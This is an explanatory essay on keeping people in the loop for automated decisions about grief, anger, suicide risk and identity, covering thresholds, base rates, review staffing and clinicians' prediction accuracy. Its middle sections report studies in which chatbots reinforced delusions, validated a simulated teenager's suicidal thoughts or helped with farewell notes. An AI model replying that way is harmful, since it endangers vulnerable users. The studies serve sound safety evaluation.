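# Human-in-the-loop design for grief, anger, fear and identity in automated systems

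## What does it mean to keep a human in the loop, and what counts as sensitive?

Human-in-the-loop design means building an automated system so that a person must act or approve before its output takes effect. Banks use it for large payments and hospitals for scans. It gets harder when the software deals with grief, anger, fear or identity, as many ordinary products now do. They resurface old photographs, score messages for suicide risk or violent intent, draft replies for crisis counsellors, and sort people by name and gender.

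A phone makes an album of happy memories and puts a woman's late husband on the cover. Facebook's Year in Review similarly showed a father a picture of his dead daughter in 2014. A man furious with his landlord types that he is going to kill him. Someone writes to a chatbot at three in the morning, "I can't do this any more, please help." A bank's telephone line, which guesses callers' gender from the pitch of their voices, greets a woman as "sir" every time she calls.

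A friend would handle most of these cases easily because the friend would know things that aren't in the data. The phone holds forty photographs of a man's face but no record of his funeral. In the case of the angry message, the data doesn't show what the man meant by it. OpenAI makes the same point about its chatbot ChatGPT in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which says that people bring up violence because of a novel, a history lesson, the news or their own lives, and occasionally because they are planning violence.

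The same message or photograph can call for opposite responses. The landlord message might deserve sympathy or a call to the police. "I can't do this any more" might be about a job. A slur can be an insult from a stranger or a word that a member of the group uses for herself. One widow wants to see her husband's photograph every anniversary, while another dreads it. In *Healed by Code*, a 2025 workshop paper on chatbots for the bereaved, Mishra argues that designers should stop nudging mourners towards "closure", because many people keep up a bond with the dead. Mishra adds that systems built on mostly Western and heterosexual accounts of grief will work worst for people whose losses get little public recognition, such as a miscarriage or the death of a same-sex partner. These claims are argued more than demonstrated, since the paper rests on a literature review and one simulated conversation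 with a chatbot.

The mistakes also affect people who are already struggling, and they can do far more harm than a bad film recommendation. A wrong guess about the 3 a.m. message can leave someone alone in danger, or send strangers to the door of someone who was only tired. If the person is angry, the landlord could also be harmed.

A workable definition is that a decision is sensitive when the right answer depends on context the system lacks, the same input can call for opposite responses, and an error hurts someone already vulnerable. The topic alone doesn't determine whether a decision is sensitive. A student's question about a massacre for a history essay is grim, but it doesn't need human review.

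The four domains differ in who has the context the system lacks. In grief and identity, it is usually the affected person, meaning the one whose emotion or identity the decision concerns. The widow knows better than any employee whether she wants the photograph, and the bank's customer knows better than any employee that she is a woman. In anger and fear, someone in a rage or a crisis may be unable or unwilling to explain, and other people's safety may depend on the answer.

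Software can now supply some of the missing context. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that a model writes about earlier signs of danger and that ChatGPT can use in later conversations for a limited time. On deliberately hard internal tests spread over several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. The notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, and a mistaken note about someone's state of mind can carry over into that person's next chat. The notes cover only self-harm and harm to others, so they don't help the widow or the bank's customer.

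### Scores, thresholds and a hundred messages

Retrieval is automatic search that selects and presents stored items, such as photographs, past cases, guidance or ready-made replies. The album cover was selected this way. A classifier is a program that gives a message, image or account a label or a risk score. One inferred the caller's gender, and another might give the landlord message 0.7 out of 1. A score leads to action only after somebody sets a threshold, the score or criterion that must be met before a system or organisation acts. Whoever sets the threshold is deciding how many people to miss and how many to bother needlessly.

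Suppose a support service receives 100 messages, and ten of the writers are in real danger. The numbers are invented, but the pattern is typical.

| | In danger | Not in danger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier flags the message | 8 | 9 | 17 |
| Classifier leaves it unflagged | 2 | 81 | 83 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of all cases judged that are true cases (here 10 of 100, or 10%). Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a judge, human or machine, flags (8 of 10, or 80%). Specificity is the share of non-cases that the judge leaves unflagged (81 of 90, or 90%). Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are true cases (8 of 17, or 47%). Sensitivity and positive predictive value are easy to confuse. A vendor could truthfully advertise that this classifier finds 80% of people in danger, even though most of the flags staff open would be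 false.

Lowering the threshold until the classifier flags all ten people in danger might also make it flag 30 of the other 90. Sensitivity would rise to 100%, specificity would drop to 67%, and staff would have 40 messages to read, a quarter of them from people in danger. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes the same trade-off using the terms recall (sensitivity) and precision (positive predictive value), and reports tolerating some false positives to get useful recall. The 10% base rate in this example is also high. As true cases get rarer, positive predictive value falls even if the classifier is no worse.

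### Why nobody can read everything

Truly sensitive conversations involve a very small share of ChatGPT users but still a very large number of people. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, with some overlap between the groups. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) used those data to estimate that more than a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT.

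OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users. If the 2025 rate of 0.15% still held across all of them, which is far from certain, it would come to 1.8 million people every week. OpenAI warned that small changes in method greatly affect estimates of such rare events, so the figure is useful only as an order of magnitude. It also leaves out bereavement, anger at other people and mistakes about identity, which OpenAI's three categories did not cover.

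The share is even smaller when counted by message. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages, or one in 2,000, contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, so a person reading at random would go through about 2,000 messages to find one. If a perfect classifier instead picked out the 1.8 million people and staff spent five minutes on each, one employee working forty hours a week could review 480 people. Reviewing everyone within a week would take 3,750 employees, or 7,500 if half of the flags were false.

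Actual staffing seems to be far below that. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that cannot keep up with the millions of ChatGPT messages it must review. Very few cases are referred to police. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, reports roughly fifteen referrals a week and notes that the company gave no baseline for comparison. Police referrals concern danger to others, so dividing them by the suicide figures would be meaningless, and nobody can tell from the total alone whether 200 is too many or too few.

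### Where a person can act

Designers therefore have to choose where to involve people. A person can write the content in advance, approve each output, handle only the cases the system passes on, or audit the results afterwards. The affected person can also decide about their own data. Most large services use several of these approaches at once.

Writing messages in advance takes the least human work per conversation, because a counsellor words a message once and thousands of people receive it. OpenAI drew on more than 170 clinicians for its 2025 update, some of whom wrote ideal responses to mental health prompts. But the writer never meets the reader, and even a well-worded condolence would badly upset someone whose relative is alive.

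In the strict sense, human-in-the-loop design means that a reviewer approves every output before it takes effect. A reviewer is a person, employed or volunteer, who checks cases or outputs that a system has passed on. A crisis counsellor might work this way with a copilot, a tool that drafts or suggests text for a person to send, edit or discard. Nothing reaches the person in crisis until the counsellor presses send. Reviewing every output takes a great deal of human time. It is also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. After forty good drafts in a row, the counsellor may only glance at the next one.

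A service that can't check everything has people handle only the cases its system passes on. Deferral means that the system hands a case to a person instead of deciding it, and triage means ordering cases so that the most urgent reach a person first. In the procedure OpenAI describes for violence, classifiers and other detection tools flag a conversation or account, and trained staff then read it alongside the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the case, find a violation (which may mean a ban) or escalate it for closer investigation. Escalation means passing a case to someone with more authority or expertise, or to someone outside the service, such as a relative or the police. OpenAI notifies the police when it judges a risk to others to be imminent and credible. However, staff see only flagged cases, and the table above includes two people in danger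 whose cases no person reviewed.

Audits examine a model's responses after it has given them. For the 2025 update, psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 model responses to serious mental health situations, and agreed with one another between 71% and 77% of the time on whether a response was acceptable. An audit therefore can't count on specialists to agree on a single right answer. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reports from leaked documents that people also read real ChatGPT users' prompts to improve the models, and that some of those chats contain sensitive personal information. This kind of audit may improve later conversations, but it comes too late to help the people whose chats are read, and it intrudes on their privacy.

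The human in the loop can also be the affected person, who can hide a face from the photo album, correct a name, or decide beforehand whom a service may contact. ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature, which OpenAI launched in May 2026, lets an adult name one friend, relative or carer for the company to alert if the user seems to be at serious risk of self-harm. It only works for people who have set it up, and when NPR investigated in September, neither its reporter nor the other users she checked with had received a prompt to set it up.

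### Approving an action and interrupting one

Companies use "human in the loop" loosely, often for any arrangement that involves an employee. A stricter test is what happens if the employee does nothing. A system that needs approval leaves the draft unsent, while one that a supervisor can only interrupt goes ahead with the action. Someone who watches automated replies on a screen and can press a button to halt a conversation is supervising in this weaker sense, which engineers often call "human on the loop".

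When staff fall behind, a system that needs their approval leaves frightened people waiting in a queue, while one that relies on them to interrupt carries on with nobody watching. Interruption also works only if someone can still stop the harm partway. That is possible in a long conversation that is going badly, but not once the widow has seen the photograph, a relative has been alerted or a police officer is at the door. The case for approval is strongest for actions like these, where a delay of some minutes may be tolerable. Approval is harder to use for a reply to someone in crisis, who may need it within seconds.

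In the case of the 3 a.m. message, ChatGPT has a human in the loop for any alert to a trusted contact, but not for its reply. The chatbot replies at once, without a person's approval. Any human judgement in the reply came earlier, from the clinicians' model answers and the company's guidelines. The company may alert the contact when its automated systems and trained reviewers have both detected a serious concern, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPTの「信頼できる連絡先」機能を発表* (2026), the Japanese version of the launch announcement.

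## Why keep a person in these decisions?

A company might leave people out of the reply to the 3 a.m. message because the reply has to be fast. Defenders of human review tend to give several reasons at once for including them: people understand what machines miss, nobody in despair should have only a machine to talk to, somebody has to answer for mistakes, and there must be someone to appeal to. These are separate arguments that require different kinds of human involvement, and evidence against one may not weaken the others.

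### Accuracy

Written out in full, the argument from accuracy goes like this:

1. The right response to a message about grief, anger, fear or identity often depends on context.
2. People pick up some context that automated systems miss.
3. The resulting mistakes do enough harm to justify the cost and delay of involving a person.
4. So a person should take part in the decision.

Researchers spent much of 2026 measuring how much systems miss, mainly for suicide risk. Testing chatbots on people in crisis would endanger them, so most studies simulate the conversation. One language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) plays a distressed user, the chatbot under test replies, and another model scores the replies against criteria that clinicians wrote.

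Because using software to grade software seems circular, *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) compared an automated judge with clinicians on 90 simulated conversations, each rated by three clinicians. The clinicians agreed with one another at 0.77, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and the automated judge agreed with their majority view at 0.81. The simulated users are a weaker part of the study, because the same clinicians gave them mixed ratings for realism.

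The best models now handle explicit danger with little trouble. *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 models, in 125 configurations, on the same 200 simulated cases. In 160 cases the user was at risk from suicide, self-harm, domestic violence or substance misuse, and the risk could emerge gradually over as many as 20 turns. Scores for handling risk ranged from 52 to 96 out of 100, with Claude Fable 5 at the top. Nearly every configuration did well on clinical judgement, with an average of 99.8. Scores varied far more, from 22 to 93, on whether the model asked questions to find out how immediate the danger was and what might protect the person. A weak model could be warm and still find out very little, but the best models now ask for much of the context a human counsellor would want.

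Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes tests by the company Mpathic, including 300 suicide-related role plays that 50 licensed clinicians designed. The models generally handled explicit suicide risk better than ambiguous cases. All of them did worse on eating disorders, where the warning sign might be a remark about discipline or fitness.

Models also make mistakes when users express distress through a request for help with a task. In August 2026 Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI behaviour, published an evaluation of 77 model variants in more than 50,000 simulated conversations with users who had suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Recent models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, but they would help with creative writing about suicide even when the details suggested that the user was writing about themselves, and a few helped with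 farewell notes. Axios' *Study* (2026), a news report on the evaluation, adds that helpful and harmful behaviour increasingly appear in the same reply. For example, a chatbot may urge someone to seek support and then supply the text they asked for. An automated check that only looked for a helpline number would pass that reply.

*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) found the same mixture in conversations with a simulated suicidal teenage girl. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 asked about suicidal intent in their first replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro later described her wish to escape as a "desire for peace" and suggested distractions. Grok 4.3 gave her crisis lines but also validated the suicidal thoughts. Despite their good first replies, Claude and GPT-5.5 had high-intensity harm rates of 8–12% and 10–23%, respectively.

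Most audits stop once the chatbot has recommended help. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens next. In September 2026, a scripted user disclosed suicidal thoughts to 17 chatbots, turned down outside help up to ten times, and then changed the subject to medieval history. All 2,550 conversations included a referral to outside help, and in 99.7% it came in the first reply. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reported less reassuring research, in which chatbots spotted distress well but frequently failed to refer people to resources. The scripted disclosures were blunt, which may explain some of the difference.

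The chatbots differed widely in how long they kept recommending outside help after the user first refused it. Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94 refusals, and Claude Opus 5.5 through an average of 0.01. When the user told Claude Opus 5 that they would rather keep talking to it, it promised to stay and checked whether they were safe, but stopped recommending outside help.

Nobody knows how persistent a chatbot should be about a user's safety. Gemini 3.7 Flash's replies almost never included a question about safety once the subject had changed, but a tenth repetition of a phone number may do little good. Only 2% of the replies urging outside help included a question about what was stopping the user from getting it. That result is more telling, because courses that train laypeople in suicide prevention treat the question as central.

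### Long conversations

Ten or twenty turns is short for someone who confides in a chatbot every night. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used the real chat histories of 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. It took 589 stretches of conversation, stopped each at successive user messages, and had newer models write the next reply. With another 350 of the person's earlier messages added before each stretch, the models' rate of failing to discourage self-harm after the user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

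The models did worse with more context, which counts against the idea that machines fail because they lack it. In the model the team examined most closely, bad replies earlier in the history explained only part of the change, so the length of the history itself seems to matter.

Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, saw a similar drift within ten turns. They ran 810 conversations between nine chatbots and simulated users who pushed for unsafe replies. The users had 30 different profiles, such as a person with mania who wants permission for something risky. Concerning behaviour grew as the conversations went on, fastest with mania and psychosis. When the team replaced the first seriously concerning reply in a conversation with a calmer one, the chatbot's later replies also improved, and the effect lasted through the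 five further turns they measured. A reviewer could make this kind of edit, but Weilnhammer and colleagues suggest that a classifier could trigger it automatically.

Chatbots don't always become less safe during long chats. 404 Media reported on a study with a simulated delusional user in which the safer models, including the newest GPT model and Claude, grew more cautious as the chat continued.

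### How quickly the accuracy argument weakens

The argument that people should stay involved because machines make mistakes gets weaker as the machines improve, and on most measures they have improved a great deal.

| Measure | Older models | Newer models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations in which the chatbot reinforced delusions or mania | 69–82% (GPT-4o, Opus 4, Gemini 2.5) | About 2–36% (newest tested) | Transluce |
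| Delusion-promoting behaviour in replies to real chat histories | 50.3% (GPT-4o) | 15.6% (GPT-5.4) | Moore and colleagues |
| Behaviour facilitating harm in replies to real chat histories | 6.7% (GPT-4o) | Under 1% (GPT-5.4) | Moore and colleagues |
| Conversations in which the chatbot still recommended outside help after ten refusals | 66.0% (GPT-5.6 Luna) | 20.7% (GPT-6 Luna) | Nepal and colleagues |

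The last row shows the opposite trend, and other models show it too. In all five pairs of versions that Nepal and colleagues compared, the newer chatbot gave up on outside help sooner. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that newer versions generally showed less concerning behaviour, but Grok was an exception. More computing effort isn't a reliable fix either. When Vowels and colleagues raised the models' reasoning settings, scores for handling risk fell slightly on average. Each release therefore needs its own test. Still, a 2024 argument for human review based on GPT-4o's mistakes would need new examples now.

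The audits also did not test any human counsellors on the same conversations. A chatbot that fails one time in ten is a reason to keep a person in the decision only if the person would fail less often, and clinicians' unaided predictions of suicide attempts are poor.

A human reviewer doesn't automatically have the context that an automated system lacks. A reviewer at a chatbot company works from the same transcript as the model, and an employee who approved a phone's photo album covers would have no more information about a funeral than the phone does. For grief and identity, accuracy is therefore mostly a reason to ask the affected person.

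In a crisis, people have one clear advantage because they can act outside the conversation. Vowels and colleagues point out that therapists and services can start emergency procedures, arrange a handover and follow up afterwards, whereas a general-purpose chatbot usually can't verify where a user is or confirm that help arrived. That advantage comes more from access than from understanding. A company could give a model the same access, but this would raise hard questions about consent, privacy and false alarms.

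### Human attention

Some people would object to a machine's condolences even if every word were perfect. Their argument is about who is speaking:

1. Someone who is grieving or frightened often wants another person to care, as well as wanting good advice.
2. A machine can supply the words but not a person's care.
3. So a person should be there for those who want one, even where the machine's words are just as good.

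*Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy* (Rubin et al., 2025) tested whether believing a reply came from a human changes how people respond to it. In nine studies with 6,282 participants, people described emotional situations from their own lives and received AI-written replies, some attributed to a human and others to an AI. Participants rated the "human" replies as more empathic and supportive, and these replies led to more positive feelings and fewer negative ones. This difference came mainly from replies that emphasised shared feeling and care. Ratings dropped when participants suspected, without being prompted, that the supposed human had used AI.

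Festor, Snels and Kleinberg note in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) that participants chose a human when they wanted emotional engagement. They would wait significantly longer for a human reply even when an AI reply was available immediately.

These results show that believing a human wrote the reply matters, but not that a human has to write it, since no human wrote any of the replies and people who thought otherwise still felt better. A company could get the whole benefit by signing its chatbot's messages with a human name. The case for keeping a person therefore also depends on the premise that people are entitled to know who is talking to them, which most people would accept. If companies have to be honest about this, the only dependable way to give someone the sense that a person cares is to involve a person who does. Copilots complicate this, because a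 counsellor may care a great deal and still send words that a machine drafted.

*Are you an AI?* (Shah, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 75,777 WhatsApp conversations between people seeking help from a crisis helpline in India and trained human counsellors who worked without AI assistance. In 1,157 conversations (1.5%), the client suspected that the counsellor was an AI. The monthly share rose from 0.8% in June 2024 to 2.6% in March 2025. Of these clients, 21.5% said they wanted a human, two said they preferred an AI, and most of the rest showed no clear preference.

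The 250 people who asked for a human account for about one conversation in 300. That figure doesn't measure how many people care about talking to a human, because anyone contacting a human-staffed helpline has probably already chosen to talk to a person, and someone who trusts that they are has no reason to mention it. Some clients may also have asked because of the automated messages that opened many of the chats.

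Clients tended to ask whether they were talking to a person after the counsellor had left a question unanswered, repeated a phrase, written something impersonal or taken a long time to reply. Shah and colleagues suggest that heavy workloads, several chats at once and standard safety scripts may explain this behaviour. A person was present in every conversation, but some clients couldn't tell. When counsellors offered reassurance, 55% of clients became less suspicious and another 28% moved on. When counsellors steered back to the client's problem without answering, just over half of clients kept pressing, left or grew frustrated.

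For the same reason, a reviewer's contribution is limited. Someone who approves a chatbot's messages behind the scenes may catch errors, but the person reading the messages gets no human attention and may never know a reviewer was involved.

### The case for preferring the machine

*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four experiments with 556 participants, who compared AI and human replies to people's emotional experiences. Participants rated the AI replies as more compassionate than human replies, including those by trained crisis responders, even when they knew which replies came from AI.

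Festor and colleagues found a similar result when they compared relationship advice from GPT-4 with advice from ordinary people. In their first experiment, with 641 participants, the AI's advice scored 4.02 out of 5 for quality, against 3.58 for the human advice. The AI also scored higher on recognising the other person's feelings and on seeming motivated to help. Neither was clearly better at seeming to share those feelings. Advice labelled as coming from an AI scored slightly lower, but the difference did not meet the researchers' standard for significance.

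This partly contradicts Rubin and colleagues. The most likely explanation is that the participants were in different positions. Rubin and colleagues had people describe their own troubles and receive an answer, while the other two teams asked onlookers to judge replies to somebody else. Onlookers had only the text to judge, whereas people in trouble may also want to know whether anyone is there. This explanation remains a guess because no study has yet settled it by varying both things at once with people in a real crisis.

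Other people want a machine because no person is involved. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 American adults with recent mental health concerns who had used AI for emotional support. Their most common reason, given by 62.4%, was not wanting to burden or worry another person. Only 40.1% said they had nobody they trusted to talk to, so many had someone but didn't want to burden them. About three-quarters found their conversations with AI helpful or relieving often or very often.

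Varadarajan and colleagues also asked how an AI should respond when a user explicitly discloses suicidal thoughts. Participants were divided on immediately connecting the user to a human, which 21.8% ranked first of six options and 24.8% ranked last. Those with the most signs of risk were the least enthusiastic about crisis resources and handovers. A service that required a handover whenever someone mentioned suicide might therefore lead the people in most danger to stop mentioning it.

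Confiding in a machine also has risks. In the same survey, 54.0% of participants said an AI had at some point normalised harmful behaviour, discouraged them from talking to others or reinforced an ungrounded belief. Among the 21 participants who had been psychiatric inpatients in the past year, 90.5% said so. These figures rely on participants' recollections and can't establish causation.

NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes how Sophie Rottenberg, 29, confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot before her death but did not tell her therapist, her parents or her best friend. Supporters of automation could cite her case because she told a machine what she had told no person, but so could supporters of keeping a person involved, because telling the machine did not bring anyone to her.

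Mental health workers are also in short supply. Weilnhammer and colleagues cite figures showing that the median country has 13 for every 100,000 people. Varadarajan and colleagues report that in the United States more than 163 million people live in areas short of mental health providers, and that nearly half of adults with a mental illness went without treatment in 2024. Many people would otherwise have nobody to turn to, whereas a chatbot is available at any hour and responds to a thousand people as quickly as to one.

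Lack of access to professional support wasn't the main motive in the survey, where 30.7% said they couldn't afford it and 29.2% said it wasn't available soon enough. But 71.3% of the participants were already in therapy or taking psychiatric medication, so we can learn little from this sample about people who can't get care.

The evidence supports offering a person to anyone who wants one and being honest about whether they are talking to a person or a machine, but not making everyone wait for a person. A chatbot can also help people reach each other. Survey participants whose AI had suggested contacting a friend, relative or peer had about twice the odds of contacting someone they trusted, whereas suggestions of professional or crisis support had no detectable link with contacting anyone. This is only a correlation, but testing it properly would be inexpensive.

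### Accountability

Suppose a reviewer dismisses the landlord message as bluster, and a week later the man attacks his landlord. The family will want to know who decided. The argument from accountability starts there:

1. When a decision like this goes badly wrong, somebody should have to explain it, make amends and face consequences.
2. Software can't do that. It has no licence to lose and no money to pay in damages.
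3. So a person should make or approve the decision.

The conclusion doesn't follow as it stands, because the "somebody" could be a company. OpenAI, Google and others already face lawsuits over people who killed themselves after discussing suicide with AI systems, and Florida has also sued OpenAI, as Axios reports. No reviewer approves ChatGPT's ordinary replies before they go out, but families and governments still have a company to sue, though they may not win.

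Putting a person in the loop can make accountability worse. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the nearest human operator in a highly automated system can end up taking the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. She calls this person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

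Elish discusses the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a valve had stuck open but a light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Operators misread the situation and received much of the blame. Elish also discusses the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions where, because of automation, they had little practice. People made real mistakes in both cases, but Elish argues that the focus on human error drew attention away from the design choices that had made those mistakes likely.

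The reviewer of the landlord message could easily be in the same position. She may have had five minutes for the case and hundreds of other cases that week. She didn't set the threshold or decide how many colleagues to hire, and she may have had no way to contact the man. The company can still truthfully say that a trained human reviewed the message. If the classifier hadn't flagged the message, she would never have seen it, but "our reviewers found no threat" would still sound like a person's judgement.

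These constraints don't excuse every reviewer. A reviewer who had the full conversation, enough time and the authority to act, but ignored a clear threat, deserves blame. It is fair to judge a reviewer by what she could have seen and what she could have changed. If she could have seen or changed very little, her approval puts a name on the decision but adds little accountability.

The argument does support making particular people answerable for the system, namely those who set the threshold, choose the staffing and decide to release the model. It also supports settling in advance who takes over and when. Vowels and colleagues say that any clinical use must establish who responds to an escalation, when responsibility passes to a clinician and what follow-up the person receives. A therapist who accepts such a case takes on professional duties, while a contractor working through a queue may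 have none beyond meeting a productivity target. The law is beginning to assign some of these duties, but a company can assign them before the law requires it.

### The ability to contest a decision

A classifier flags a man's message about killing his landlord, a reviewer agrees, and the man loses his account. He appeals, saying the message was dialogue from his novel. Who should read his appeal?

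1. People should be able to challenge a serious decision about themselves and have it changed if it is wrong.
2. A challenge only works if whoever hears it can consider reasons that the original decision left out.
3. Automated systems can't consider reasons that fall outside their inputs and rules.
4. So a person should hear the challenge.

The claim about automated systems was true of older classifiers, which turned a message into a score such as 0.7 and could not consider a person's explanation. It is much less true of a language model, which can read the man's appeal, ask to see the chapter and compare it with what he wrote before. The best models question simulated patients well enough to suggest that they could do this competently, and they could do it within a minute. Many people would prefer that to a form letter from an overworked employee six weeks later.

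Even if the model is good at listening, the system that made the original mistake may well repeat it on appeal, and a different model may have similar blind spots. A human reviewer working from the same guidelines can also repeat the mistake, so the man needs an independent judge, and for now the easiest one to find is often a person.

The other difficulty is authority. If a bank calls a woman "sir", software could correct her record. But her real complaint may be that the bank shouldn't guess anyone's gender from their voice. A system can't fix that by reviewing her case again, however carefully, unless it has the power to change the bank's policy. Someone at the bank has that power, but her appeal won't change the policy if it never reaches them.

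A decision isn't open to challenge just because a person makes it. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 21.3% of participants had turned to AI partly because they were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional. One feared being admitted to hospital, a decision they might be unable to stop, because nobody could then watch their husband, who has Alzheimer's.

Appeals also rarely help people whom a system wrongly ignores, such as the two people in danger whom the classifier missed in the earlier example. Unlike people it wrongly flags, who can complain, they usually don't know that it made a decision. And an appeal comes too late for actions that can't be reversed, such as telling a mother that her son is suicidal. People need a chance to object before such actions. The son, for instance, could be asked first or could choose a contact while he is well.

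### Which arguments would survive a better model?

Suppose tests showed that a chatbot recognised distress as well as an excellent counsellor and stayed consistent over thousands of messages.

A model that could listen to reasons and reply better than employees would defeat most of the argument from accuracy. Having an employee approve its replies would add delay and perhaps some mistakes. A widow would still know things about her own grief that the model didn't, but the remedy is to ask her. Services would still need people to visit, phone and follow up, at least until they gave the model the means to arrange those things itself. Such a model would also defeat the part of the argument from contestability that assumes machines can't listen to reasons.

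Some people want to know that a human being has heard them. Better wording from an automated system can't satisfy that wish, and it would be dishonest to pretend that a person had listened. This reason for keeping a person involved hardly applies to those who find it easier to talk to a machine.

Accountability would also remain a reason to keep a person involved even if models improved, since a lower failure rate doesn't settle who answers for the remaining failures. But this is a reason to have people with power over the system, and only a weak reason to have a reviewer approve outputs one by one. A better model could make that reviewer's position worse. After a year with no good reason to overrule it, she would be poorly prepared for the one case where she should, and her name would be on the approval. Somebody would also still need the authority to change bad rules, because a model can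 follow the bank's policy exactly and still wrongly call a customer "sir".

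## How accurately do people judge emotion and risk?

A reviewer who overrules a classifier improves the decision only if her judgement is better than the classifier's. Often nobody finds out, because no later event shows whether a joke was hateful or a face was angry. Suicide and self-harm are an exception, because hospitals record which patients return and researchers can compare what clinicians predicted with what happened.

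### Clinicians' predictions of self-harm

*Accuracy of Clinician Predictions of Future Self-Harm* (Woodford, Spittal and colleagues, 2019) pooled eight evaluations containing 22,499 predictions. Clinicians in Britain, the United States and Australia had sorted patients by risk without a scoring tool, mostly in emergency departments. Follow-up lasted between one month and two years. Clinicians had rated as high-risk about 31% of the people who later harmed themselves or attempted suicide (sensitivity 0.31) and 15% of those who didn't (specificity 0.85).

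The sensitivity figure is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.18 to 0.50. Like a classifier's sensitivity, it also depends on the threshold for calling a patient high-risk. Where clinicians had used three levels of risk, Woodford and colleagues generally merged "medium" with "low", so a medium-risk patient who later self-harmed counts as a miss. One evaluation merged "medium" with "high" and put 66% of cases in the high-risk group, compared with 8–20% in the others. Adding up the raw counts from all eight evaluations gives a sensitivity of 52% and a specificity of 69%.

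The area under the curve (AUC) is one measure of accuracy across thresholds. It is the probability that a judge ranks a random true case above a random non-case, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. In *Development and validation of the Durham Risk Score*, Kimbrel, Beckham and colleagues (2021) calculated an AUC of 0.60 from Woodford and colleagues' raw counts.

Clinicians may be somewhat better than these figures suggest. Patients labelled high-risk often get extra care, and if the care prevents self-harm, the prediction counts as a false alarm. Nobody knows how large this effect is. But it does little to explain why about 11% of the patients whom clinicians did not label high-risk harmed themselves. In the general hospitals, the rate for all patients was only 13–17%.

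Specialist training doesn't seem to help much. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidelines for England, examined two British studies of repeat self-harm within a year. According to NICE's *Evidence review for risk assessment and formulation* (2022), mental health staff were no better overall than emergency department staff at identifying who would harm themselves again, and psychiatrists were no better than mental health nurses.

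Looking for different signs might not help clinicians much. Franklin and colleagues (2017) reviewed 365 studies that had followed people over time, covering 16 types of risk factor, from psychiatric diagnoses to biological markers. According to *Suicide risk assessment* (Teismann, Janssen and Heering, 2026), the review found that prediction had not improved in fifty years and that any single factor did only marginally better than chance. Kimbrel and colleagues add that no category of risk factor had an AUC above 0.61 for predicting suicide attempts.

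Teismann and colleagues point out that no sensible therapist judges a patient by one factor. But combining factors has helped less than most people would expect. In *Known unknowns and unknown unknowns in suicide risk assessment*, Large, Galletly and colleagues (2017) describe their earlier analysis of 53 samples of psychiatric patients, in which models with two factors predicted suicide about as well as models with ten or more.

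### The base rate

Even a much better judge would struggle to predict self-harm, because it is rare. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 100 of whom will self-harm, clinicians would flag 31 of the 100 and 135 (15%) of the other 900, based on Woodford and colleagues' pooled figures. Of the 166 flags, 31 would be right, or 19%.

If only 10 of the 1,000 will self-harm, clinicians with the same skill will flag three of them and about 149 of the other 990. Only 2% of the flags will be right.

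The general formula comes from Bayes' theorem:

Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

Sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity) is the positive likelihood ratio, the number by which a flag multiplies the odds that a patient will self-harm. For clinicians it is 0.31 ÷ 0.15, or about 2. When 100 patients in 1,000 will self-harm, a flag raises the odds from 1:9 to about 2:9. When only 10 will, a flag raises the odds from 1:99 to about 2:99, so self-harm is still very unlikely.

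When an outcome is common, even a mediocre judge's predictions can look accurate. In *Comparison between clinician and machine learning prediction*, a study within a treatment trial, clinicians predicted which of 131 patients would injure themselves after treatment. They were right about 61% of the patients they flagged, compared with Woodford and colleagues' 22%. But their AUC was a modest 0.65, and almost half of the patients with known outcomes injured themselves, so flagging patients at random would have been right about half the time.

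Predictions of suicide itself are far less accurate. Teismann and colleagues cite a hypothetical test with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity. In a group where one person in five will die by suicide, 96% of the test's flags would be correct. In the US population, where about 13 in 100,000 people die by suicide each year, only 1.3% of its flags would be correct.

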